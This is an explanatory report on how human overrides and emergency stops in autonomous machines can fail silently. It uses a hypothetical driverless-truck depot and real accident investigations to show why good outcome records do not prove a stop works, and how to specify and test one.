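# How to Check That a Human Override or Emergency Stop Still Works in an Autonomous System

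## What a human override is made of and how it can fail without notice

A human override lets a person stop an automated system, take over from it or refuse an action it is about to take. Examples include the red button on a factory robot, the brake pedal of a car that steers itself, and the screen on which a clerk rejects a payment proposed by software. Companies and regulators often let autonomous systems, which work without a person directing each step, operate among people on the understanding that somebody can intervene.

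That understanding can become false without anyone noticing, because people rarely use an override. Normal use tests the ordinary parts of a machine every working hour. If a truck's battery is flat, for example, the truck delivers nothing and somebody goes to look. But a truck with a broken stop button delivers as much as it did before, so the fault can remain for months while trips, uptime and complaints all look normal.

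Engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when someone actually needs the override. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described one in *Packaging manufacturer fined for second time in less than a year* (2026). In January 2025 a worker at a plant in Telford was cleaning a laminating machine when a rag caught between two rollers and pulled the worker's hand in up to the wrist. A colleague hit the emergency stop at once, which let the worker free the hand, but the injuries were still serious. If the stop had already failed, the plant might well have found out only when the colleague pressed it.

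This report uses an invented freight depot as an example, and all the depot's figures are illustrative. Fifty driverless trucks move trailers around a yard. Each truck has stop buttons on its body for anyone standing nearby. The control room can stop any truck by radio, and a remote operator can help a stuck truck.

### The links of the override channel

The override channel is everything between a person's decision to intervene and the machine reaching a safe state. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related machine controls, covers most of this channel. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that under the standard a safety function runs from a triggering event through input, logic and output to the safe state. In a human override, the triggering event is a person's decision, so the channel must also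 include that person.

**The person** can fail by lacking authority. A night-shift operator at the depot sees a truck heading for a parked van, but the operator's login only allows watching, or the operator believes that only the shift manager may halt a truck. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and treat human authority and override separately from the everyday division of work. Who controls the robot can change from minute to minute, but only within limits set by the power to override. Someone has to design that power into the system and grant it to named people.

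**The control device** is the button, lever, pedal or typed command. A common fault is a welded contact. Pressing a stop button should separate two pieces of metal and interrupt a current, but if an earlier surge has fused them, the current keeps flowing even though the button still moves and clicks. Purpose-built emergency stop buttons have a rigid mechanism that breaks light welds, but the relays behind them usually rely on a spring to separate their contacts.

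**The signal path** carries the decision to the machine, by wire or by radio. In July 2019 a 95 kg drone went out of control about a minute into a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The pilot's colleague tried the kill switch by typing a command into a laptop with a radio transmitter hanging from its USB cable, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

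The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) that the drone's kill switch had passed its pre-flight check on the day of the crash. The crew had also checked the range of the ordinary control radio by carrying the drone's control box to the edge of the flying area, but they never did this for the kill switch, which used a different frequency. The kill switch's radio link was one-way, so nobody could know it had dropped until they tried to use the switch. It is hard to say what failed in the air. After the crash, investigators found that a relay and a power lead had come off the switch's circuit board, and once they put these back, the switch worked every time.

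**The logic** is the electronics or software that turns an incoming signal into a command to the motor and the brakes. Suppose a software update at the depot renumbers the messages between a truck's radio unit and its drive computer, and the programmers leave the stop message off the new list. The radio unit still receives the stop and passes it on, but the drive computer discards it, and normal driving and unloading are unaffected.

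**The actuator** is the part that does the physical work, such as a brake, a valve, or a switch that cuts motor power. Worn brake linings may still stop an empty truck in time but not one with a loaded trailer. An actuator can also be too weak from the start. In September 2025, the cable joining the two cabins of Lisbon's Glória funicular gave way at its attachment. The *Nota Informativa* (2025) from GPIAAF, Portugal's accident investigation agency, reports that the upper cabin's brakeman quickly applied both the pneumatic and manual brakes, with no effect on the cabin's speed. The cabin derailed after about 170 metres and struck a building at about 60 km/h.

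Early evidence indicated that the brakes, as configured, could not stop a moving cabin unless the cable connected it to the other cabin as a counterweight. A visual inspection that morning had found nothing wrong with the cable or brakes. Daily service would not have exposed the weakness either, because the cable was always attached. According to Diário de Notícias' *GPIAAF formaliza recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026), sixteen people died and the final report is due by March 2027, so this account of the brakes is provisional.

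**The safe state** is the condition the override should bring about. For a yard truck, that means standing still with power removed. An actuator can move and still not produce the safe state. When the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, the last defence against the runaway well was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades on the seabed that should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the blades most likely did receive the command to close on the night of the explosion. The pipe had buckled off-centre between them, so they cut only part of it and the well kept flowing. At the depot, a truck can similarly stop in an unsafe place, such as across the fire lane or on a ramp where its parking brake cannot hold it.

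### Kinds of override

Every override has much the same links, but what the person does differs from one kind to another, so a dangerous failure looks different too.

| Kind | What the person does | Example of a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Presses a button on or near the machine, which halts until someone resets it | A welded relay keeps the motor powered |
| Takeover | Steers, brakes or decides in place of the system | The automation does not release the controls |
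| Remote stop or assistance | Halts, redirects or advises the machine from a distance | The radio link drops, or the operator is busy with another machine |
| Veto or approval | Rejects or permits an action before it happens | The action goes ahead without the person's answer |
| Dead-man device | Lets go of a pedal or grip, or stops responding | Someone has wedged the pedal down |

An emergency stop ends whatever the machine was doing. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes it from interventions that change the system's behaviour temporarily and then let it resume. In Herrmann's example of a self-parking car, the driver may pause the car while small children pass, take the wheel to avoid tree roots, or tell it to turn further from the obstacle this once. The automation resumes control after each of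 these interventions, and users need to see clearly when that has happened. Otherwise, a depot worker who believes a truck is still on hold may walk in front of it after automation has resumed.

Veto and approval look alike on a screen, but they fail differently when a message is lost. If a payment needs approval, a lost message stops it from going out, and somebody complains. If a person can only veto the payment, it goes out despite the lost message, and from the outside this looks the same as if the supervisor had no objection.

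A dead-man device stops a system when a signal it normally receives is lost. If a train driver collapses and releases the pedal, the train brakes. The signal doesn't have to come from a person. The Deepwater Horizon's automatic "deadman" was meant to close the shear ram if the seabed equipment lost its power, communication and hydraulic lines from the rig. The explosion probably severed those lines.

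### Safe and dangerous failures, revealed and hidden

Engineers sort the faults of a safety device by their effect. A safe failure stops the machine needlessly, while a dangerous failure would keep the override from working when someone needs it. The same component can fail either way. A relay that sticks open keeps the truck from moving, but if it sticks closed, the stop button does nothing.

Safe failures get noticed because somebody has to restart the truck. But staff who lose an hour a day to needless stops will be tempted to bypass the device (disable it on purpose), which is itself dangerous. DGUV notes that under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, designers should give people as little reason as possible to bypass a safety function.

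Some dangerous failures trigger a warning. For example, a lamp in the control room shows that truck 31 has lost its radio link, so the staff can park the truck. A hidden failure, also called a latent or undetected failure, is a dangerous failure that nothing reveals until someone tests the override or tries to use it.

The Deepwater Horizon's deadman had several hidden failures. Either of its two redundant control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could close the ram. Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery and left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, someone had wired a valve's two coils to pull against each other instead of together, so the valve would have stayed shut with both coils live. The CSB concluded that another flat battery had probably disabled one coil, which left the other free to open the valve. If so, the deadman fired that night only because the flat battery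 cancelled out the yellow pod's wiring fault.

The redundancy made this harder to notice, because when one of two redundant units fails, the system still appears to work, and the fault remains until the other unit fails too. According to *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*, in the trade magazine WorkBoat, the crew regularly tested the parts of the equipment that they needed for daily drilling, but neither the rig's owner nor BP regularly tested the emergency systems for hidden faults. At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required a test of the deadman.

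### What fail-safe wiring can and cannot do

Designers can choose a circuit that turns some dangerous failures into safe ones. On each depot truck, a small current runs in a loop through all the stop buttons on the body and the coil of a relay. While the current flows, the relay stays closed, the motor has power, and air pressure holds the spring-loaded brakes off. Pressing any button breaks the loop, so the relay opens, the motor loses power, and the springs apply the brakes. A broken wire, a loose plug, or a dead power supply has the same effect. These faults might otherwise have disabled the emergency stop, but here they halt the truck, and a mechanic finds them the same day.

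The Goodwood drone had the opposite arrangement. Its relay passed power to the flight controller whenever the kill switch had no power, so the switch could stop the aircraft only with a charged battery, a working radio link and a string of intact jumper wires. The AAIB noted that the loss of any one of those wires would have disabled the switch. Reversing the circuit would have exposed such faults, but every brief radio dropout would then have made the 95 kg aircraft fall. Fail-safe wiring suits machines that can safely lose power at any moment, as a yard truck nearly always can.

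Even on a truck, the method reveals only faults that interrupt the current. It does not reveal faults that keep the current flowing, such as a welded contact, or two chafed wires that touch and carry the current around the button so that pressing it has no effect.

Testing the loop also doesn't show whether the parts beyond it work. At Glória, an emergency device at the top of the line cut the electricity when the cable lost its load, as designed, and the loss of electricity should have applied the pneumatic brakes automatically. According to GPIAAF, those brakes were too weak to stop the car, whether applied automatically or by hand.

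Fail-safe design is undermined when an override needs energy to act. The Deepwater Horizon's deadman had a fail-safe trigger, which was set off by losing the lines to the rig. But closing the ram then required battery-powered valves, and a flat battery on the seabed goes unnoticed until someone measures its charge or needs to use it.

The depot can copy the wire loop over radio by having the control room send each truck a heartbeat, a signal at fixed intervals. The truck brakes when the signal stops, so a lost link stops the truck. But the heartbeat can still arrive while the drive computer discards every stop command, as it would after the faulty update. Further automatic checks can catch some of the remaining faults, and engineers call the share they catch diagnostic coverage. Finding the rest takes a full-path test, in which someone uses the override and watches whether the truck reaches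 its safe state.

### The depot's basic figures

The depot's radio stop uses the wireless version of the loop, but it still has hidden failures. Each truck has an average of one per 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous running. Across 50 trucks, over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 4.4 hidden failures.

On average, each truck needs a radio stop once every two years, so the fleet needs 25 a year. Most failed stops dent a trailer or do no damage, but one in 20 injures someone.

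The standards treat this as a rarely used function. DGUV explains that ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions with more than one demand a year and refers designers to another set of standards, IEC 61508, for those with fewer. A press operator who trips a light curtain every few minutes tests it each time, but if a truck's radio stop fails tonight, the truck will drive for another two years, on average, before anyone needs the stop, and its normal deliveries will not reveal the fault.

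The hourly rate also leaves out systematic failures, which DGUV lists separately. People introduce these through mistakes in specification, implementation or later modification. The hourly rate describes components that fail one at a time, on one truck or another, but systematic failures do not occur at a steady rate. The update that drops the stop command, for example, would cause 50 hidden failures at the depot in a single night.

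## Why good results do not show that the override works

Suppose the faulty update disables the radio stop on all 50 of the depot's trucks on the first of the month. At the end of the month, the manager checks the regular report on deliveries, uptime, complaints and injuries and sees nothing unusual. Judging safety from figures like these is called outcome-based monitoring. It costs almost nothing because the depot already collects the figures.

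But a broken radio stop leads to an injury only if someone needs it while it is broken and the failure then causes harm. Both are uncommon, and the manager has to multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of an injury.

### How long harm takes to appear

If none of the radio stops worked, 1 in 20 of the depot's 25 demands a year would lead to an injury. That is 25 × 1/20 = 1.25 injuries a year, so the first injury would come after 292 days on average.

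If demands arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing no injury in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of injuries in that period. For one month, m is 1.25/12, or about 0.104, and the chance is 0.90. It falls to 0.73 over three months and 0.29 over a year. The depot could therefore go a year without an injury even if none of its radio stops worked.

A month without injuries is therefore weak evidence that the stops work. Suppose the manager had put the chance that the update broke the stops at 10%. Counting only injuries from failed stops, a month without injuries was certain if the stops work and 90% likely if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the manager should now put the chance that the update broke them at about 9%.

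If the stop has failed on only one truck, the failure takes far longer to show up. When the stop is needed once every two years, the average time to an injury is 40 years, and the depot will have scrapped the truck by then.

Suppose a depot with 50 trucks never tests their radio stops and repairs one only after it has failed in use. On average, each stop works for about 11.4 years and then stays broken for two, until somebody needs it, so it is broken about 15% of the time. Once the fleet has been running for some years, about seven trucks have a broken radio stop on any given day. Stops would fail when needed nearly four times a year, but these failures would cause only about one injury every five years, so the injury record would look good for years at a stretch.

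### What a run of successful stops proves

The manager might reasonably answer that the depot can count successes as well as injuries. Each time an operator sends a stop command by radio and the truck stops, the channel has worked from end to end. The depot then needs to know how many such successes would show that the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the stop fails when someone needs it, is acceptably low.

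A simple rule estimates how high the chance of failure could plausibly be after n successes in a row. Eypasch (1995) presented it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, drawing on a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest p for which such a run still has at least a 5% chance. For n above about 30, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

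Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. These records were compatible with a true risk of 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

The depot needs about 300 stops without a failure to show by this method that the PFD is below 0.01. At 25 real demands a year, that takes 12 years. After one year without a failure, the depot can show only that the PFD is below about 0.11, so as many as one stop in nine might fail. If a single stop fails, the total needed rises to roughly 470 demands, which takes nearly 19 years.

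*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% in such a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this good would occur at most 5% of the time. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To claim that, an assessor has to start from a prior, a statement of how likely the various failure rates seemed before the trials began.

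*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that assessors should use what they already know, which the 3/n rule leaves out. Its example is a new contrast dye for X-rays, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors start from the belief that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, the bound falls to 0.11% with the same patient data.

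The objection is fair. If the supplier has tested the depot's radio stop thousands of times on a bench, those tests can add to the evidence from the 25 good stops in the yard. But most of the confidence then comes from the bench tests, which used software that the update has since replaced. Winkler and colleagues also show how much the starting belief, or prior, matters when the run is short. After 20 trials without an event, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral give upper bounds on the event's probability from almost zero to 13%. With a year's worth of demands, the depot's result would largely reflect what it had assumed at the start.

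### What the 3/n rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but real demands often aren't. If truck 31 has a bad sensor and operators have to stop it eight times in a week, those are eight trials of one truck's channel, probably in the same corner of the yard and under the same aerial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined how an assessor's doubts about independence affect reliability claims. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen because a long unbroken run is also what one would expect if outcomes come in streaks, and the run would then contain much less information than its length suggests. A few isolated failures among the successes are evidence against streaks.

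The rule also assumes that the trucks are alike. Suppose 49 radio stops always work and truck 17's never does. The average PFD across the fleet is then 0.02, and the chance that a year's 25 demands all fall on other trucks is 0.60. The manager would most likely see no failures that year, and the average would not measure the danger to someone standing in front of truck 17.

Conditions also have to stay the same, and over 12 years they won't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has run without failure through autumn and winter and will now run through spring and summer on the same roads. Its method counts the winter record towards the summer only if the assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Similarly, successes from before a software update count only as far as someone can argue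 that the update did not damage the stop, which is what the manager wants to find out.

Finally, a stop can be wrongly recorded as a success for the override. Suppose an operator sees a truck rolling towards a parked van and presses stop, and the truck stops. The log shows a successful radio stop, but the truck's own obstacle sensor may have applied the brakes while the drive computer discarded the radio command. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a related problem with automatic safety monitors in cars. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that the car had to brake, so an assessor has to work out from the logged data what would have happened otherwise.

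Salako and Muhammad also found that coarse logs, which record that a failure happened but not which kind, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The depot's log would be coarse in this way if it lumped needless stops together with failed stops. To count a stop as a success for the radio channel, the depot needs to know when the command arrived and what triggered the brakes.

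### Why a better machine hides a dead override for longer

Suppose the driving software improves, so that the fleet needs only five radio stops a year instead of 25. Every wait calculated so far then becomes five times as long, because the dead stops were discovered when someone needed them.

| | 25 demands a year | 5 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for an injury if every radio stop is dead | 292 days | 4 years |
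| Average wait for an injury if one truck's stop is dead | 40 years | 200 years |
| Time to collect 300 real demands | 12 years | 60 years |
| Trucks with a dead stop on a typical day, if nobody tests | about 7 | about 23 |
| Average time between injuries from failed stops, if nobody tests | 5.4 years | 8.6 years |

The last two rows are surprising. A failed stop now goes unnoticed for ten years on average, almost as long as a stop works before it fails, so nearly half the fleet ends up without a working stop. Demands have fallen by 80%, but injuries from failed stops have fallen by only about 37%. Without testing, every hidden failure lasts until the stop fails in use, and making demands rarer mostly postpones that.

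Five years without an incident is a poor reason to trust the radio stop, because the depot has used it only 25 times in that period. The record may be a reason to trust the trucks, but the manager is likely to take it as evidence that the stop works too.

### Five days at Fort Totten

In June 2009 the Washington metro lost a safety function, automatic train protection, in much the same way. This function keeps trains apart without anyone pressing a button, so it is not a human override, but its failure was similarly hidden. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, shows almost hour by hour how normal the results looked.

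The metro divided its track into about 3,000 sections, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter at one end sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train entered the section, its wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the signal. When the receiver lost the signal, the control system marked the section as occupied, sent the train a permitted speed, and held back any train behind it.

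Like the wire loop on the depot's trucks, this fail-safe design could not reveal a fault that kept the signal present. Near Fort Totten station, the transmitter's electronics produced a stray signal that travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The receiver responded as it would to an empty track.

The stray signal became strong enough to interfere with train detection on 17 June, after a crew replaced one of the parts that couple the circuit's signal to the rails. The crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its design limits, so that the circuit would register as vacant. In later tests, the NTSB found that the circuit failed to detect trains at 55% power but not at 30% or 60%.

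For the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it, yet nearly all of them crossed safely. The system sent speed commands only to trains it could detect, and a train without a command defaulted to a permitted speed of zero. Each train therefore began to brake when it entered the section, coasted into the next one, and sped up again once the system detected it. Nobody reported this. Operators often lost their speed commands for a moment in heavy traffic, so a brief slowdown was not unusual.

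On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, though it was allowed 45 mph. Like the others, it lost its speed command, but it was moving too slowly to coast out and stopped entirely within the section, where the system could not detect it. The next train, number 112, had been standing at a zero speed command for a few seconds when its permitted speed returned to 55 mph, and it accelerated automatically.

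The operator of the striking train used the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence hid part of the stopped train's rear until the trains were 470 feet apart. The NTSB calculated that even instant braking from there would have slowed the striking train only to about 24 mph before impact. The trains collided at about 49 mph. The operator and eight passengers died, and ambulances and buses took 52 people to hospital. As far as investigators could tell from the surviving cars, the brake had worked, but it could not make up for a protection system that had stopped working five days earlier.

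### What the metro could have noticed

The control centre's software could detect some faulty track circuits, and it would have raised an alarm at each false reading from this one. But the metro's circuits set off about 8,000 such alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, most of them from about 100 troublesome circuits. Managers had classed these alarms as minor. If no controller acknowledged an alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

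The software also displayed more than 1,000 nonexistent "ghost" trains a week. To keep the screens clear, it removed, without an alarm, any train whose track readings had all vanished for 30 seconds. It would have removed a real train too if the track circuits had lost it for that long.

Maintenance staff came closer to finding the fault. The new part had left the circuit "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and vacant with no train there. The installation crew reported this before going off duty, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. The next day another crew ran a routine test by placing a shunt, a low-resistance link that imitates a train's axle, across the rails near the transmitter. The circuit detected the shunt there, and the crew concluded that the circuit was safe.

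After the collision, investigators repeated the test at three points. The circuit detected the shunt at the transmitter end, detected it on and off at the receiver end, and did not detect it at all in the middle. The metro's engineers already knew this could happen and had issued a bulletin in June 2005 telling technicians to test the middle as well. The NTSB (2010) told the metro's general manager in a letter that none of the five technicians and one supervisor it interviewed knew of the bulletin, although all six had been working there when it came out.

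The bulletin followed two near-collisions in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. A controller had misrouted a train, traffic backed up behind it, and one train stopped in the middle of a section whose circuit could not detect it. The operator of the following train saw it and braked, stopping about 50 feet short. That train then moved into the same section and also went undetected, and the next operator stopped about 20 feet short of it. When engineers later examined the circuit's records, they found that it had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the records began. It seems that for nearly 17 years, no train had stopped in that section while the circuit was failing and another train was close behind.

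After Rosslyn, the engineers also wrote a program that searched the metro's stored data for lost trains. A four-car train cannot clear a section within three seconds of entering the next one, so if a section turned vacant less than three seconds after the next turned occupied, the first section's circuit must have lost the train. The engineers ran the program weekly at first. After about a year, they handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly on data from three hours of peak traffic.

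It is unclear whether anyone ran the program. Some managers said that staff ran it monthly or even weekly, but the superintendent responsible could find no record of any run. Even monthly runs might well have missed the fault in the Fort Totten circuit, because a fault that lasts five days has only about a one-in-six chance of overlapping with a monthly check. But they should have caught the fault in another circuit just south of the station, which had repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007, despite several repairs after which technicians had declared it sound. After the collision, the metro ran the program twice a day on all its circuits.

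Three days after the Fort Totten collision, the metro's board received a safety presentation. It covered injuries in stations, in car parks and on escalators, along with derailments, fires and doors that had opened wrongly, but not progress on the faults that safety auditors had found. The NTSB argued that counting injuries and unsafe acts could not predict an accident like this one, and that the metro should have used operating data, inspection results and staff reports of near misses.

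### What results are good for

Near misses are results too, and at Rosslyn they revealed a flaw that analysis had missed. In 1980 the metro had commissioned a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, but it did not cover failures inside the track circuits. Two frightened train operators exposed such a failure one evening. It might have gone unexamined if an engineer looking into the misrouted train had not happened to overhear someone mention the emergency braking about an hour and a half later and asked for the data.

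At the depot, failed stops are the most useful results to collect. If the update has disabled every radio stop, the first injury takes 292 days on average, but the first failed stop takes about 15, and the chance of a month without a failed stop is 0.12. A manager who hears of every failed stop will therefore probably learn of a fleet-wide failure within the month. This depends on the operator reporting that the truck kept rolling, even though it missed the van and nobody was hurt. It also depends on the failure being fleet-wide, because if only one truck's stop is dead, the wait for its first demand is still two years.

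Unexpected stops are also worth investigating. If truck 22 halts for no clear reason three times in a week, its radio link may be getting weaker. Patterns by location matter as much as patterns by machine. At Fort Totten, almost every train lost its speed command at the same spot for five days. No single train operator could see this pattern, but someone who compared the operators' experiences might have. Supervisors' interventions are also worth counting, although a falling number can mean either that the trucks have improved or that the supervisors are paying less attention.

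Results can also reveal hazards that no check of the override would cover. Every radio stop in the depot may work perfectly while forklift drivers keep swerving to avoid trucks that take a corner too wide. A channel check tests for failures that somebody has thought of, while complaints and odd incidents can also arise from problems that nobody anticipated.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen. A classic method, which goes back to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. If the depot logged 40 unusual incidents last quarter and six were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 15%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops this idea for testing before release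 and gives an upper limit on that chance, which developers can update after each output they observe. These methods rely on observed events, however, and a broken radio stop produces none while nobody needs to stop the truck.

Operators of very large fleets can learn more from results. With 5,000 trucks and the same rates, an operator would see 2,500 demands a year and could collect 300 successes in about six weeks, which would be good evidence that the latest update had not disabled the radio stop everywhere. But the average PFD could be just below 0.01 even if the stops on nearly 50 trucks never worked, and the operator would have to check the trucks themselves to find those.

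## Setting out what the override must do and choosing what to check

Checking the trucks themselves begins with deciding what counts as a failure. The requirement "a human can stop it" is too vague, because almost any test result would satisfy it. A truck would pass even if it rolled on for 30 metres after the operator pressed stop.

A requirement that can fail a test names who may act, from where, under what conditions, how fast, to which safe state, and for how many machines at once. For the depot's radio stop, it could read:

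> Any operator on duty can stop one truck or all 50 from either console in the control room, without asking permission. Each truck comes to rest within 8 metres of where it was when the operator pressed stop. This holds anywhere in the yard, at any speed up to 5 m/s, with the heaviest permitted trailer, on wet ground, and during a mains or internet failure. The truck then stays stopped, with its motor power off and its parking brake on, until somebody resets it.

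The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) sets several requirements that the depot can adapt. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely, and the machine must not operate while this supervisory function is inactive. Each remote control must clearly identify the machine it controls. Remote-controlled machines must stop by themselves if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", which the regulation leaves the designer to choose.

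The regulation requires an emergency stop to work at all times and in every operating mode, but it exempts the travelling function of mobile machines, so the depot has to write that guarantee into its own requirement. It also permits a supervisor's remote actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area. That condition makes sense for starting a truck, but if a designer applied it literally to stopping, a dead camera would disable the stop.

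The right safe state also depends on the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. For a yard truck, the requirement only needs to list the exceptions, such as the fire lane.

### The time budget

A truck travelling at 5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 25/6, or about 4.2 m, to stop. It continues at full speed until the brakes take hold, so every 0.1 s of delay adds 0.5 m. The 8 m limit leaves about 0.77 s between the press and full braking. The depot could divide that time as follows, assuming for simplicity that the brakes take hold all at once after 0.3 s.

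| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Console registers the press | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Radio carries the command | 0.2 s | 1.0 m |
| Drive computer acts on it | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
| Truck brakes to a standstill | 1.7 s | 4.2 m |
| Total | 2.4 s | 7.7 m |

The operator's reaction takes longer than all the electronics. If the camera picture arrives 0.3 s late and the operator needs 1.5 s to notice the danger and press stop, the truck covers another 9 m in that time, and the whole stop takes nearly 17 m. The radio stop therefore cannot protect someone who steps out 10 m ahead of a truck, so the truck's own obstacle sensor has to do that.

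The braking figure must also hold in the worst permitted conditions. If a loaded truck decelerates at only 2 m/s² on wet ground, braking alone takes 6.25 m and the total rises to almost 10 m, which exceeds the limit even though nothing has broken.

### Tracing what the override depends on

To trace dependencies, an engineer follows one stop command from the button to the brakes and lists everything that must work along the way. The depot console needs mains power. Before it sends a command, it checks the operator's rights with a login service, which runs in a cloud provider's data centre in another region. The command then passes through the fleet server and a radio mast to the truck, where the drive computer must run a software version that recognises it. Someone authorised to stop trucks must also be at the desk.

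For each item, the engineer asks what happens to the stop if that item fails, and what else would fail with it. The login service is a weakness because an internet fault 300 km away could leave an operator unable to stop a truck. The depot can remove this dependency by letting anyone at the console stop a truck and requiring a login only to restart it. Someone in the control room could then halt the yard without good reason, but that is a much smaller danger.

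Drawings go out of date, so the engineer should confirm the list by experiment. With one truck in an empty part of the yard, someone can unplug the internet connection and press stop, then repeat the trial with the console on battery power.

The trace should include what happens to the whole fleet when a shared service fails. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis halted in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that one passenger saw an on-screen message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Other passengers, stopped on an elevated ring road, were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides.

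A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars halted because they lost their connection to the company's cloud platform, and that they were designed to stop where they were when this happened. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that the company had still not published the cause, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. According to 凤凰网, a draft Chinese national standard would require automated cars to use their on-board systems to handle a lost connection.

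The depot's trucks also brake when they stop receiving the control room's heartbeat signal, so one failed transmitter would halt all 50. The requirement should therefore specify who clears the fire lane afterwards and how they do it without the radio.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose the depot adds a second radio stop, and each stop fails on 1 demand in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But if a tenth of each stop's failures come from events that disable both, such as a power cut at the mast they share, both fail on about 1 demand in 900. Engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared, here one tenth, the beta factor.

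Services under separate contracts, or separate devices, may still depend on a shared part. In July 2022 a failure in the core network of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off both mobile and fixed-line customers for 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). A depot that relied on Rogers for both its trucks' mobile data and its landline to the yard would have lost both. Rogers has since reported to the regulator on separating its mobile and fixed-line core networks, according to the CRTC's *General Information* file on the outage.

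The danger is greater when a stop command travels over the same network as the function it must stop, because one fault can both create the need for a stop and block it. Suppose the yard network carries both the trucks' traffic instructions and the stop commands, and camera video overloads it 1% of the time. During those overloads, stop commands arrive several seconds late, although the much smaller heartbeats still get through.

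Trucks following outdated traffic instructions are more likely to need stopping, so demands for a stop are more common during overloads. If a fifth of all demands arise then, a fifth of all stops come too late, even though the network runs well 99% of the time. If demands came at random, only 1% of stops would be late. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes a similar case from December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights and caused a spike in Waymo cars' requests to remote staff, which delayed the replies.

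The depot can give the stop its own radio channel and power supply, but it then has to range-test that channel too, which the Goodwood drone's crew did not do. A cheaper measure is to send heartbeats through the same queue as stop commands. An overload that delays the commands then also delays the heartbeats, which makes the trucks brake.

### What systems-theoretic hazard analysis adds

Tracing dependencies finds parts that can break, but is less good at finding cases where every part works and the truck still stops too late. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these cases by treating harm as a result of inadequate control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, map who controls what, ask how each command could become unsafe, and then look for what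 could cause this.

A stop command at the depot could be unsafe in four ways. The operator might not send it, send it when the truck is on a ramp where its parking brake cannot hold, send it too late, or release it while someone is still under the trailer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and duration as particularly hard to overcome in AI systems, because people and AI can act at different speeds.

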